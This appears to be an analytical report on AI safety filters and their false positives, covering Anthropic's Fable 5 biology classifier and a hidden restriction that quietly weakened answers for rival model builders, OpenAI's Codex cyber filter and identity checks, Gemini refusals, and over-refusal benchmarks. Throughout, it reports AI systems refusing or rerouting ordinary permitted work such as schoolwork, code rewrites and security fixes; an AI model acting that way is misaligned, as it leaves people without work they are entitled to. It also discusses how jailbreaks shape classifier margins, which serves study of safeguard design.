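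The other reason, Anthropic explained in August, was that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a good argument against waiting, because without Fable 5, biologists would still have been using Opus 4.8, and so would everyone else. The broad filter left biologists worse off than a delay only by the time they lost to unexpected blocks. The delay is a weaker argument against releasing the model with a somewhat narrower filter, which would have helped students and patients at some added risk.

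Releasing early also changed who bore the losses from the filter's slow improvement. Before release, each week spent on the filter costs the developer all the revenue the model would have earned. After release, the developer loses only some revenue from the blocked subjects, and users in those subjects bear most of the other losses. Anthropic may have worked just as hard on the filter after June 9, but it had less to lose from delay.

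### From written rules to a safety margin

Anthropic builds the classifier from a "constitution", a set of written rules that separates allowed biology content from content it wants to block. It develops training data based on those rules and trains a smaller model on the data. The classifier also has to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past it.

Anthropic aims to block harmful and dual-use requests, and it also blocks a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. At launch, that margin included nearly all ordinary biology requests.

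The margin allows for attackers who adapt, as well as for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier gives an openly dangerous request a 60 percent chance of being harmful, and a skilled attacker can reword it to score 2 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would catch only careless attackers. To catch the skilled one, Anthropic would have to block everything that scores 2 percent or more, including many honest questions that resemble the disguised request. Disguise is fairly easy in biology because legitimate work can involve the same steps as an attack. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

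A margin also limits the damage from a successful jailbreak, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only content that is probably harmless. Anthropic made this point about Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, and in its view the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only such content.

### What a fallback does to the threshold

Anthropic could set such a wide margin partly because blocked users still got an answer from Opus, which it described as a far better experience than an outright refusal. If that is right, the fallback reduces R, the total loss from a false positive, so a lower threshold makes sense.

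Suppose the earlier figures of $2 for a false positive and $2,000 for a miss assume that the filter refuses outright. If it falls back to Opus instead, and Opus's answer is worth 80 percent as much to a harmless user as Fable's, a false positive costs 40 cents. Opus may also give a harmful user some of the help they wanted, so the fallback might prevent $1,800 of harm instead of $2,000. With these numbers, the joint threshold, which counts everyone's losses, drops from about 0.1 percent to about 0.02 percent. It is then worth triggering the filter on requests less than a quarter as likely to be harmful.

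The developer's own threshold can drop further than that. A refused customer may complain or leave, but one who gets a decent answer from Opus may hardly mind, and Anthropic still sells that answer. The developer that fears lawsuits bore 10 cents of each $2 refusal. If it bears only 1 cent of each 40-cent fallback, its threshold falls from about 0.01 percent to about 0.001 percent. That takes it from a tenth of the joint threshold to a twentieth, so the developer overblocks by more even though each false positive hurts users less.

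The 80 percent is also an average over very different tasks. Opus can explain natural selection well enough for nearly anyone. But Anthropic says Fable's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so a fallback hurts the user most in the middle of a big research project. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back.

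### Who ran into the filter

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

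Some of the blocked work was programming rather than biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity from RNA data, and wanted Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) described preparing a detailed plan with testing instructions, which the filter rejected immediately, and the system offered Opus 4.8 instead. Patro had already used Opus models to rewrite other software from the same lab, so the fallback offered nothing that wasn't available before Fable came out.

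A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how crude the launch filter was. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
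| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The write-up emphasizes that the filter blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, but with so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. There is stronger evidence that the filter reacted more to a question's subject than to its danger. For example, it blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes.

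In the same test, an automated script sent questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a blocked question produced an error message and no answer from Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Claude Code as switching to Opus automatically, so the test's setup or the version used probably explains the difference. An error like this can halt a larger automated job. People who got errors faced the full effects of a refusal, under a threshold that made sense mainly for users whose blocked questions went to Opus.

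### The restriction that users could not see

For about two days, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that weakened answers for people building rival models. Anthropic then replaced it with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, as software developer and AI blogger Willison (2026) recorded on June 11.

The original *System Card* had disclosed the restriction in a passage that Willison quoted and Anthropic has since replaced. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quoted the methods Anthropic could use, which were altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training that made the model worse at the task. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

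Someone who sees a block can reword the request, take it to a competitor, apply for looser safeguards or report a mistake. A hidden trigger removes these options because the user doesn't know about it. They may spend days looking for a bug in their own work, which makes R larger. They also can't complain or cancel a subscription over it, so the developer's share b is close to zero. In the threshold formula, the threshold approaches zero as b does, so a developer that looked only at its own losses would weaken any answer with the slightest chance of helping a rival.

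Anthropic hid the safeguard because a visible one takes longer to make robust, since attackers can probe it. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed the company to release it quickly "with very few false positives". But each false positive does more damage when the safeguard is hidden. If a visible fallback costs a harmless user 40 cents and a hidden one costs $20 in wasted work, hiding the safeguard helps users only if it cuts the number of false positives more than fiftyfold, and users had no way to check whether it did.

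Critics also objected that the restriction favored Anthropic. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic justified the restriction in the *System Card* by arguing that rivals might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. But the restriction also served the company's commercial interest, which made it particularly unsuitable as a safeguard that only Anthropic could observe.

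Users remained suspicious after the safeguard ended. In November, Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that users were again accusing Claude of undermining machine-learning research. One of them, Pietro Schirano, had built a tool that sends such work to the rival models Astra and Neon. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is running. However, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, including work on kernels, which are low-level programs for chips.

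When a skill is limited in training, no trigger fires, so the user gets no notice or fallback, and nobody can count the false positives. Schirano may have been seeing the effects of that training, or ordinary mistakes. If they were ordinary mistakes, Anthropic was losing business over blocks that never happened, and its decision in June to hide real blocks probably made the accusation easier to believe.

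### What changed in August, and what stayed blocked

Anthropic replaced the broad biology filter after only about 40 days of public use, not counting the suspension in June. The new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing. It was meant to let through questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. It went live on August 6 in Anthropic's own apps and platform, but customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

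The new filter still blocked much dual-use biology, including drug design, and Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. So professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic promised them verified access, and blocked biology requests now went to Opus 5, a better model than the previous fallback. In Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic still routes many flagged biology queries to weaker models.

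When fallbacks fall by 85 percent, false positives can fall by a different percentage, because some fallbacks are correct. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, of which 100 were for harmful or dual-use requests that Anthropic meant to block. The new filter would produce 150. If it still catches all 100 of those requests, the other 50 fallbacks are false positives by Anthropic's definition, down 94 percent from 900. If it misses half of them, there are 100 false positives, and 50 of the 850 eliminated fallbacks were for requests the filter should have stopped.

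### Fitting the published rates together

The published rates seem to conflict because they count different things.

| Rate | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | June | Sessions with a fallback, all subjects | Anthropic |
| About 0.03% | June | Traffic affected by the hidden AI-development restriction, as forecast | thezvi |
| 36% | June | Exam questions blocked in eight chosen subjects | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |
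| About 85% lower | August | Biology fallbacks, before and after the update | Anthropic |

A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request is lower than the rate per session. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering the filter, a 5 percent session rate would mean that about one request in 390 triggered it.

Anthropic's low average and the users' complaints can both be accurate, because the triggers were concentrated in a few subjects. If 4 percent of sessions involved biology and all of them triggered the filter, while only 0.5 percent of other sessions did, the overall rate would be about 4.5 percent. That would match Anthropic's announcement, yet a biologist would be blocked every time.

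The 85 percent cut applied only to biology fallbacks, so taking 85 percent off the overall June rate would also give the wrong rate for August. In the same example, the cut brings the overall rate down to about 1.1 percent. If biology had accounted for only 1 of the 4.5 percentage points, the overall rate would still be above 3.6 percent. The stricter cybersecurity filter introduced in July also pushed the overall rate up.

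### Why Anthropic narrowed the filter

Anthropic announced on launch day that it aimed to narrow the filter, so complaints can't explain that decision. They may explain how quickly it acted and what it fixed first. But their effect is hard to separate from the effect of better training data, because Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to improve the classifier. It also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

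Anthropic also had money at stake, since each fallback replaced a Fable answer with a cheaper Opus one, and some customers were thinking of leaving. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude in part because of the interventions. This is one account from someone whose business benefits when customers use several models, and it appeared on September 1, after the biology update. It suggests that some of the cost of false positives was reaching Anthropic, but not how much came from the lower price of Opus answers and how much from customers being drawn to competitors.

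Anthropic's choice of what to unblock is better evidence. A company that mainly wanted revenue might have started with drug developers, who would presumably pay well for a model that, by Anthropic's account, sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work about tenfold. Anthropic kept drug development blocked and started with health questions and schoolwork, where missing a dangerous request would do the least harm. A developer that takes H seriously would choose this order under the threshold rule. But so would a company that mainly wanted to stop the jokes, because far more people ask about their symptoms than about toxins.

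Anthropic may have narrowed the filter by using better training data. It says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that the boundary also moved to let more requests through. Better discrimination can reduce false positives without adding misses, while moving the boundary alone would add some. To tell how much each change contributed, an outsider would need both versions' miss rates on the same set of requests.

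A false positive harms the user less when the fallback is Opus 5 than when it is Opus 4.8. By itself, that would justify blocking more, so the improved fallback probably wasn't the reason the filter was narrowed.

Anthropic faced the same pressures from complaints, competitors and lost revenue over its cybersecurity filter, but it made that filter stricter on July 1, after the government's intervention, while it was working to loosen the biology filter. Axios reported that by September 1 some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Ordinary commercial pressure was apparently enough to loosen both filters eventually, but in July Anthropic had just lost its best model for 19 days over a cybersecurity miss, a far greater loss than annoyed programmers could threaten.

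## OpenAI's cybersecurity filter in Codex: identity checks as the price of access

Four months before Fable 5 came out, OpenAI put a cybersecurity filter on Codex, its agent for writing and running code. The filter sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, and users could regain the stronger one by verifying their identity. An honest user could get a looser filter by giving up some time and privacy. In return, OpenAI got information about the user that the request couldn't provide.

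### The filter at launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, so it applied the safeguards it requires for models that can. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, but that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale.

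A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then rated how dangerous it was. OpenAI wanted to stop plainly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials from someone else's system. It also restricted "high-risk dual-use" work, such as large-scale scanning for weaknesses, which both attackers and defenders do.

OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately hard cases, including requests on the border between low and high risk. The published rates imply that for every 100 user prompts it should have flagged, the model caught about 78 and wrongly flagged about 132 others. For every 100 of the AI's answers it should have flagged, it caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others. Ordinary traffic has fewer borderline cases, so these rates don't show how often a typical programmer would be blocked. But they show that OpenAI preferred flagging too much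 to flagging too little, and the system card states that the company "put safety first" and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

OpenAI also counted flags by account. Every logged-in user started with full access, but those who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep it. This spared most programmers the check. But because the check depended on the classifier's flags, someone flagged by mistake could lose the better model and have to hand over identity documents to get it back.

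Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the older GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for programmers. The guide still named GPT-5.2 as the fallback in April, when Codex users could choose GPT-5.5. In July, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) named GPT-5.2 as the fallback for GPT-5.6. Because the fallback stayed the same, each new model made a false positive worse for the user, which under the threshold rule was a reason to block less.

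### The February switch

On February 12, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different. Their post, *Ask HN* (2026), includes a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber described the switch as silent and later reported that it had happened again despite verification.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged too many people. A bug had caused some of the mistakes, and once OpenAI fixed it, the affected users could apparently return to GPT-5.3-Codex without verifying their identity. A notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* told rerouted users that they could regain access to the model by verifying. It also said OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex, and by April the product displayed them. Until then, users could easily mistake a safety measure for a fault in the model, as with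 Anthropic's hidden restriction on AI development.

When a fault in Codex wastes users' allowances, OpenAI usually compensates them by resetting their usage limits. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) lists such a reset in May, but the only one it lists for February was a launch promotion. A reset would have been modest compensation anyway, because it restores an allowance but not lost working time.

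Complaints continued after the bug. In April, a user reported being flagged during routine work on a program's interface, and OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. Such reports help OpenAI and future users, but the person who files one may get little from it, since OpenAI has told users that feedback does not immediately remove checks on an account. Some users couldn't tell what to dispute. One developer complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that a warning didn't identify the prompt that triggered it. On October 29, OpenAI added clearer explanations of safety blocks to Codex, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

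### The July rollback

Codex also has an automatic reviewer called Guardian, which is separate from the cybersecurity filter. OpenAI describes it as a second Codex agent that decides whether to allow an action when the main agent tries to cross a boundary, such as a limit on what it may access. Guardian largely protects users from mistakes by their own agent.

Version 0.144.0 of Codex, released on July 9, changed the reviewer's instructions. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, the new instructions led the reviewer to treat routine uploads of code to a user's own private storage as data theft. Four days later, OpenAI restored the old version. In its release note, OpenAI called the problem "a prompting regression" and did not describe the false positives.

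OpenAI fixed this in four days, but users were still complaining about the cybersecurity filter five months after its launch. One reason is that restoring old instructions is easier than improving a classifier. Another may be that when the reviewer lets a bad action through, the damage falls mostly on the user, so OpenAI risked little by going back to the old instructions. An attack that gets past the cybersecurity filter instead harms third parties, and OpenAI may get the blame.

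OpenAI also lets companies and individual users customize the reviewer's policy. That makes sense when the same person suffers from both kinds of error. OpenAI couldn't let users customize the cybersecurity filter in the same way, because attackers would customize it too.

### What verification requires now

OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak Access, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals who want Blue must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and secure their account with a physical security key. In February, a user in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* described the check as a government ID plus a selfie video, and complained that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough.

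The table's terms for Anthropic's cybersecurity program come from techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry post by an engineer who read the requirements after being blocked.

| | OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Anthropic's cybersecurity program |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant provides | Identity check, paid plan, physical security key | ID or passport |
| Waiting time | Check may be quick, but access depends on further review | Several business days |
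| Data retention | Existing settings stay as they are | Applicant gives up any exemption from retention |
| Who may be left out | Under-18s, people in some regions, anyone who fails the check | Approval not guaranteed |

Anthropic's retention condition may matter more to a company than the identity check. A firm that has arranged for Anthropic not to keep its code must give up that protection to get help securing the code. OpenAI handles retention separately, though approval for Daybreak does not by itself entitle a customer to zero data retention.

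OpenAI reviews organizations separately. In biology, it has considered only researchers at approved organizations, so an independent scientist can't qualify just by proving their identity. Anthropic has a separate program for life-sciences work.

Users may have to verify their identity more than once. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1, 2026 to meet the new security requirements, and anyone whose account security lapses must repeat the identity check. OpenAI also found a technical error in its own verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

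Approval doesn't remove every block either. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra, the flagship model, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user is separately approved for Red.

Deployers also risk being held responsible by OpenAI for what their customers do. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can suspend an entire organization's access for up to seven days over suspicious activity. If the deployer includes an identifier for each end user in its requests, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. For most deployers, adding the identifier should be much less of a burden than losing the model for a week.

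### How an identity check separates users

Economists call this "screening". A company that can't tell good customers from bad ones sets a requirement that only the good ones will find worth meeting.

Suppose verification costs an honest user $100 in time, equipment and lost privacy. An attacker who verifies also leaves a record of their name that the police could find. If that raises the chance of being caught by 5 percentage points, and being caught would cost the attacker $200,000, verification adds an expected cost of $10,000. Many attackers will therefore stay away, while an honest user who expects more than 50 wrongful blocks, each costing them $2, will sign up.

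Suppose 10,000 users each send the same ambiguous request, which is harmful only if the sender is an attacker. If a false positive still costs $2 and a miss $2,000, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1 percent.

| Group | Honest users | Attackers | Chance of harm | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | Block |
| Verified | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | Allow |
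| Unverified | 1,900 | 96 | 4.8% | Block |

Without verification, the filter should block everyone, which costs the honest users $19,800. With verification, the unverified honest users lose $3,800 and the four verified attackers do $8,000 of harm, for a total of $11,800. Verification therefore saves $8,000 each time everyone sends one such request. Verifying 8,000 people costs $800,000, so the scheme recovers its cost after 100 requests per person.

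Verification also helps OpenAI find attackers. According to the system card, false positives add to automated and human review, which can delay detecting malicious users. If reviewers can set aside most flags from verified users, they have far fewer innocent cases to search through.

### Where screening fails

Stolen identities can remove the benefit of identity checks, because an attacker using someone else's passport no longer risks being named. If 20 attackers passed the check instead of four, the chance of harm among verified users would be about 0.25 percent. The filter should then block verified users too, and 8,000 people would have verified their identities without gaining access. OpenAI's list of remaining risks includes failures by its identity-verification vendor and banned users returning under new names.

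A stricter check reduces this risk, but users pay most of its cost. Suppose a security key costs each of the 8,000 verified users another $50 and keeps out three of the four attackers. The keys cost $400,000 and prevent $6,000 of harm per round of requests, so they are worth buying only if each user sends at least 67 such requests. A developer that bears half the harm saves $3,000 per round and pays nothing for the keys, so its only reason not to require them is that some customers may leave.

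Screening also makes things worse for honest people who don't verify their identity. In the example, the chance that a request from an unverified user is harmful rises from 1 percent to 4.8 percent, even though the honest users haven't changed their behavior. If the developer responds by lowering the threshold for blocking unverified users, the honest ones will be blocked more often than before the scheme existed.

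Many of them have ordinary reasons not to verify. A student who expects ten wrongful blocks would spend $100 to avoid $20 of trouble. Daybreak is unavailable to 17-year-olds, people in unsupported regions, and people without accepted identity papers, however honest they are. A small firm spreads the fixed cost of an application over fewer requests, and it may have nobody whose job is to handle the paperwork. OpenAI has also barred companies with managed workspaces from extending their access to customers, so a security consultant can't share it with small-business clients.

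*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* cites a user complaint that false positives had blocked the verification process itself, and reports that some applicants waited weeks.

### The defenders' objection

People who protect computer systems argue that these filters block them more than anyone else. The engineer techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer eventually confirmed and fixed the flaw with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. techtipsy points out that criminals can use such models without asking for approval.

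Measurements from 2026 support part of this complaint. Some filters in the Google DeepMind and Vals AI tests described earlier triggered on most security-related requests. But neither test sampled defenders' daily work, so neither shows how often a working professional gets blocked. OpenAI's figures come from hard cases, but those include the borderline requests defenders are likely to make.

Better classifiers would solve only some of this, because defenders need many of the techniques in OpenAI's high-risk category. The uses OpenAI lists for Trusted Access include penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find the weaknesses, and taking malware apart to see how it works. An unverified defender doing this work can therefore trigger the filter even when it works as OpenAI intends.

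OpenAI replies that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step of a repair or of an attack. The company acknowledged that its filters might affect security professionals while it calibrated them, and presented verification as a way to get its best tools to defenders first. It also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work, but these go to teams OpenAI selects and don't compensate programmers whose work the filters wrongly block.

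OpenAI also expected other providers to release models with similar skills soon, including open-weight ones. This is a good reason to equip defenders quickly, and also a reason to block less, because a filter prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

Blocking a defender can also hurt third parties. If a blocked repair leaves a 2 percent chance of a $10,000 breach, the false positive costs $202 instead of $2, and the joint threshold rises from about 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. At that threshold, the filter in the screening example should let even the unverified group through. The loss is smaller if the engineer soon finds another way to make the repair, as techtipsy did, but a small business without a security engineer may not find one.

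An identity check also doesn't establish whether the user has permission to work on a particular system. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* suggests that filters should factor in whether the user is working in a trusted code repository. That might have helped techtipsy, who could prove control of the product. It would help a penetration tester working on a client's system less. It also can't settle every case, because code in someone's own repository may be a copy of software that thousands of other people run.

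## Gemini's stricter filters and what users do about refusals

In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began complaining that it refused harmless requests. The app had no setting for loosening its filters, so an annoyed user could complain, leave a bad rating or stop using it. Reactions like these account for most of a developer's share of the harm from a false positive, which is b in the threshold formula.

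### The August update

According to *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the AI complaints blog The AI Downside, the refusals started with a version that Google released around August 26. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users on Google's support forum described blocked stories and roleplay, and some said a mention of blood brought up a crisis helpline. One user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, and got a security warning.

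Some of the evidence in the post may be older than the update. The post cites one user's 26 tests, in which the filters blocked harmless prose but let explicit drawings through, and dates them to both August 9 and September 9. Users were also complaining about AI Studio, Google's site for developers, before the August version came out, though the post treats it as part of the same tightening. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one of these users found the filter milder than two months earlier and wondered whether Google had reacted to criticism between March and May. Others found it erratic, and one reported that AI Studio blocked a request in Persian but accepted the same request in English.

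Google does not appear to have explained the August change or responded publicly to the complaints about it. The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) reported that seven weeks earlier, on July 8, Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the app, had asked users what Gemini still did badly, received more than 1,700 replies and responded to the top ten.

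### Where the fall from 4.66 to 3.86 comes from

The AI Downside, citing MWM, which sells data on mobile apps, also reported that the app's score on Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86 among reviews written after the update. These figures probably don't describe the score that people see in the store. If they did, the 0.8-star drop would suggest that b is large.

In July, the tracking site AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* page listed a Play Store score of 4.57 from 40.7 million ratings, with about 646,000 new ratings a week. Even if two weeks of new ratings at that rate, about 1.3 million, were all one star, a plain average of 4.66 would fall only to about 4.55. Google Play gives recent ratings extra weight, so its displayed score can move faster, but a fall of 0.8 stars in two weeks would still be surprising. MWM may have averaged a much smaller set of ratings, perhaps only those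 attached to written reviews left after the update.

Gemini's displayed rating on Apple's App Store hardly changed. Tech Dev Notes, another tracker, recorded 4.72 stars before the update, and AppFollow's *Google Gemini* page still showed 4.7 for the September 23 version.

Even a real fall among reviewers would be hard to blame on the filters alone, because a lot else was changing:

- The app's model changed. An AppFollow listing from July 28 names Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the September listing names Gemini 3.8 Flash.
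- On August 6, three weeks before the update, Shapiro (2026), in *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?*, reported complaints about endless text loops, lost context and tighter usage limits.
- In early September, users objected that the app required them to let Google train on their data, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026).

MWM named Google's removal of image-editing features, which was unrelated to safety, as a key reason for a backlash against another update.

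Later surveys have the same problem. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported that over 60 percent of more than 1,200 voters in a November reader poll thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. The poll didn't ask why, and readers chose whether to vote. In October, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) had already reported that Google had taken its Pro models away from subscribers to its $4.99 plan and its newer models away from free users.

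### How refusals affect votes and conversations

Better evidence comes from studies that compare refusals with answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to 49,938 pairs of answers. He distinguishes "ethical" refusals, which cite safety, law or morals, from "technical" ones, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price.

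| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal beat a normal answer only 4 percent of the time. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. Answers with a warning did as well as normal ones, so voters seem to have minded the missing answer more than the moral comment.

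A refusal looks especially bad on Chatbot Arena because the voter can usually see a competitor's answer beside it. Voting against a refusal is also easy, whereas switching chatbots may mean losing old conversations and learning a new product.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to study what people did after a refusal. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with answered ones would be misleading. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user sent another message. For Koala-13b, an open model, the raw gap between refused and answered users was 21 percentage points, but the estimated effect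 of the refusal was 3 points.

Four of the models appeared in two sets of conversations, which made 19 combinations of model and conversation set. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, a refusal cut the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13 and then 10 points in two later versions. The effect depends on the users as well as the model. With the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

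These figures don't directly measure lost customers. They cover only the rest of one conversation, on research-oriented sites whose users skew toward enthusiasts and testers, and they don't separate false positives from correct refusals. They also don't show whether users who stopped typing came back later, or whether those who continued were satisfied. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78 percent of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so those users stayed but spent time retrying.

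Kireyev also cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues of a bank's chatbot, in which about 45 percent of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, although the failure may not have caused the abandonment. Customers can also stop using the chatbot while keeping their bank account.

### What softer wording changes

A developer can reduce the backlash without changing which requests it blocks. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate eight responses each, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. "Partial compliance", which gives general information without actionable details or a stated refusal, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants' assigned motives made almost no difference,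 and they preferred full answers even when playing someone malicious.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 responses from a system that refused never, occasionally or frequently. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were occasional but not when they were frequent. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. Participants still liked them less than false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Nor did refusals lead them to consider the system's other answers more accurate. A developer that trained its model on satisfaction scores like these would reward it for guessing instead of admitting it can't answer.

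Like a fallback, softer wording can reduce the developer's loss more than the user's. If a vaguer, friendlier response halves complaints but leaves users almost as badly off, the developer's own threshold falls by about half while the joint threshold barely changes. With partial compliance, as with Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development, the user may not notice that anything is missing.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

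Since reactions depend on much besides the filter, researchers also test refusals directly. They write harmless prompts that look harmful, send them to a model and count the refusals. A typical prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to answer.

Most of this work started with two collections of prompts. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts written by hand, and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) has 80,000 automatically generated ones in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) describes both and builds on OR-Bench.

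Nobody can read that many answers, so another language model usually judges whether each one is a refusal. The hard cases are answers that sound cooperative but leave out what the user wanted. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the judge counted such overly cautious answers separately from real answers. Its labels matched human labels with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges also face the same base-rate problem as filters. If a model refuses 1 percent of requests and the judge mistakes 1 percent of normal answers for refusals, about half of the refusals it counts are actually normal answers.

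Kim and Kim also found a simple way to make a model answer more safe prompts. Safety training often uses example answers that open with a stock apology and then explain the problem. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on such examples and another on the explanations alone. The safety part of the training data had only 256 examples. The first copy properly answered 39 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, and the second answered 71 percent. On one set of harmful prompts, both copies complied 2 percent of the time, but on another, the first complied 2 percent of the time and the second 6 percent.

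*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that take audio input. The researchers paired an alarming sentence with background sound that makes it innocent, such as the noise of an emergency response. Four language models checked that each pair was harmless in context. In a sample checked by people, 92 percent of the sentences sounded harmful alone and 95 percent were harmless with the background. The table compares refusals of the combined recordings with refusals of the sentence alone. The last column is calculated from each model's published combined accuracy score.

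| Model | Refused with the innocent background | Refused the sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | about 83% |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0% | about 41% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | about 90% |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | about 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.8% | about 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | about 83% |

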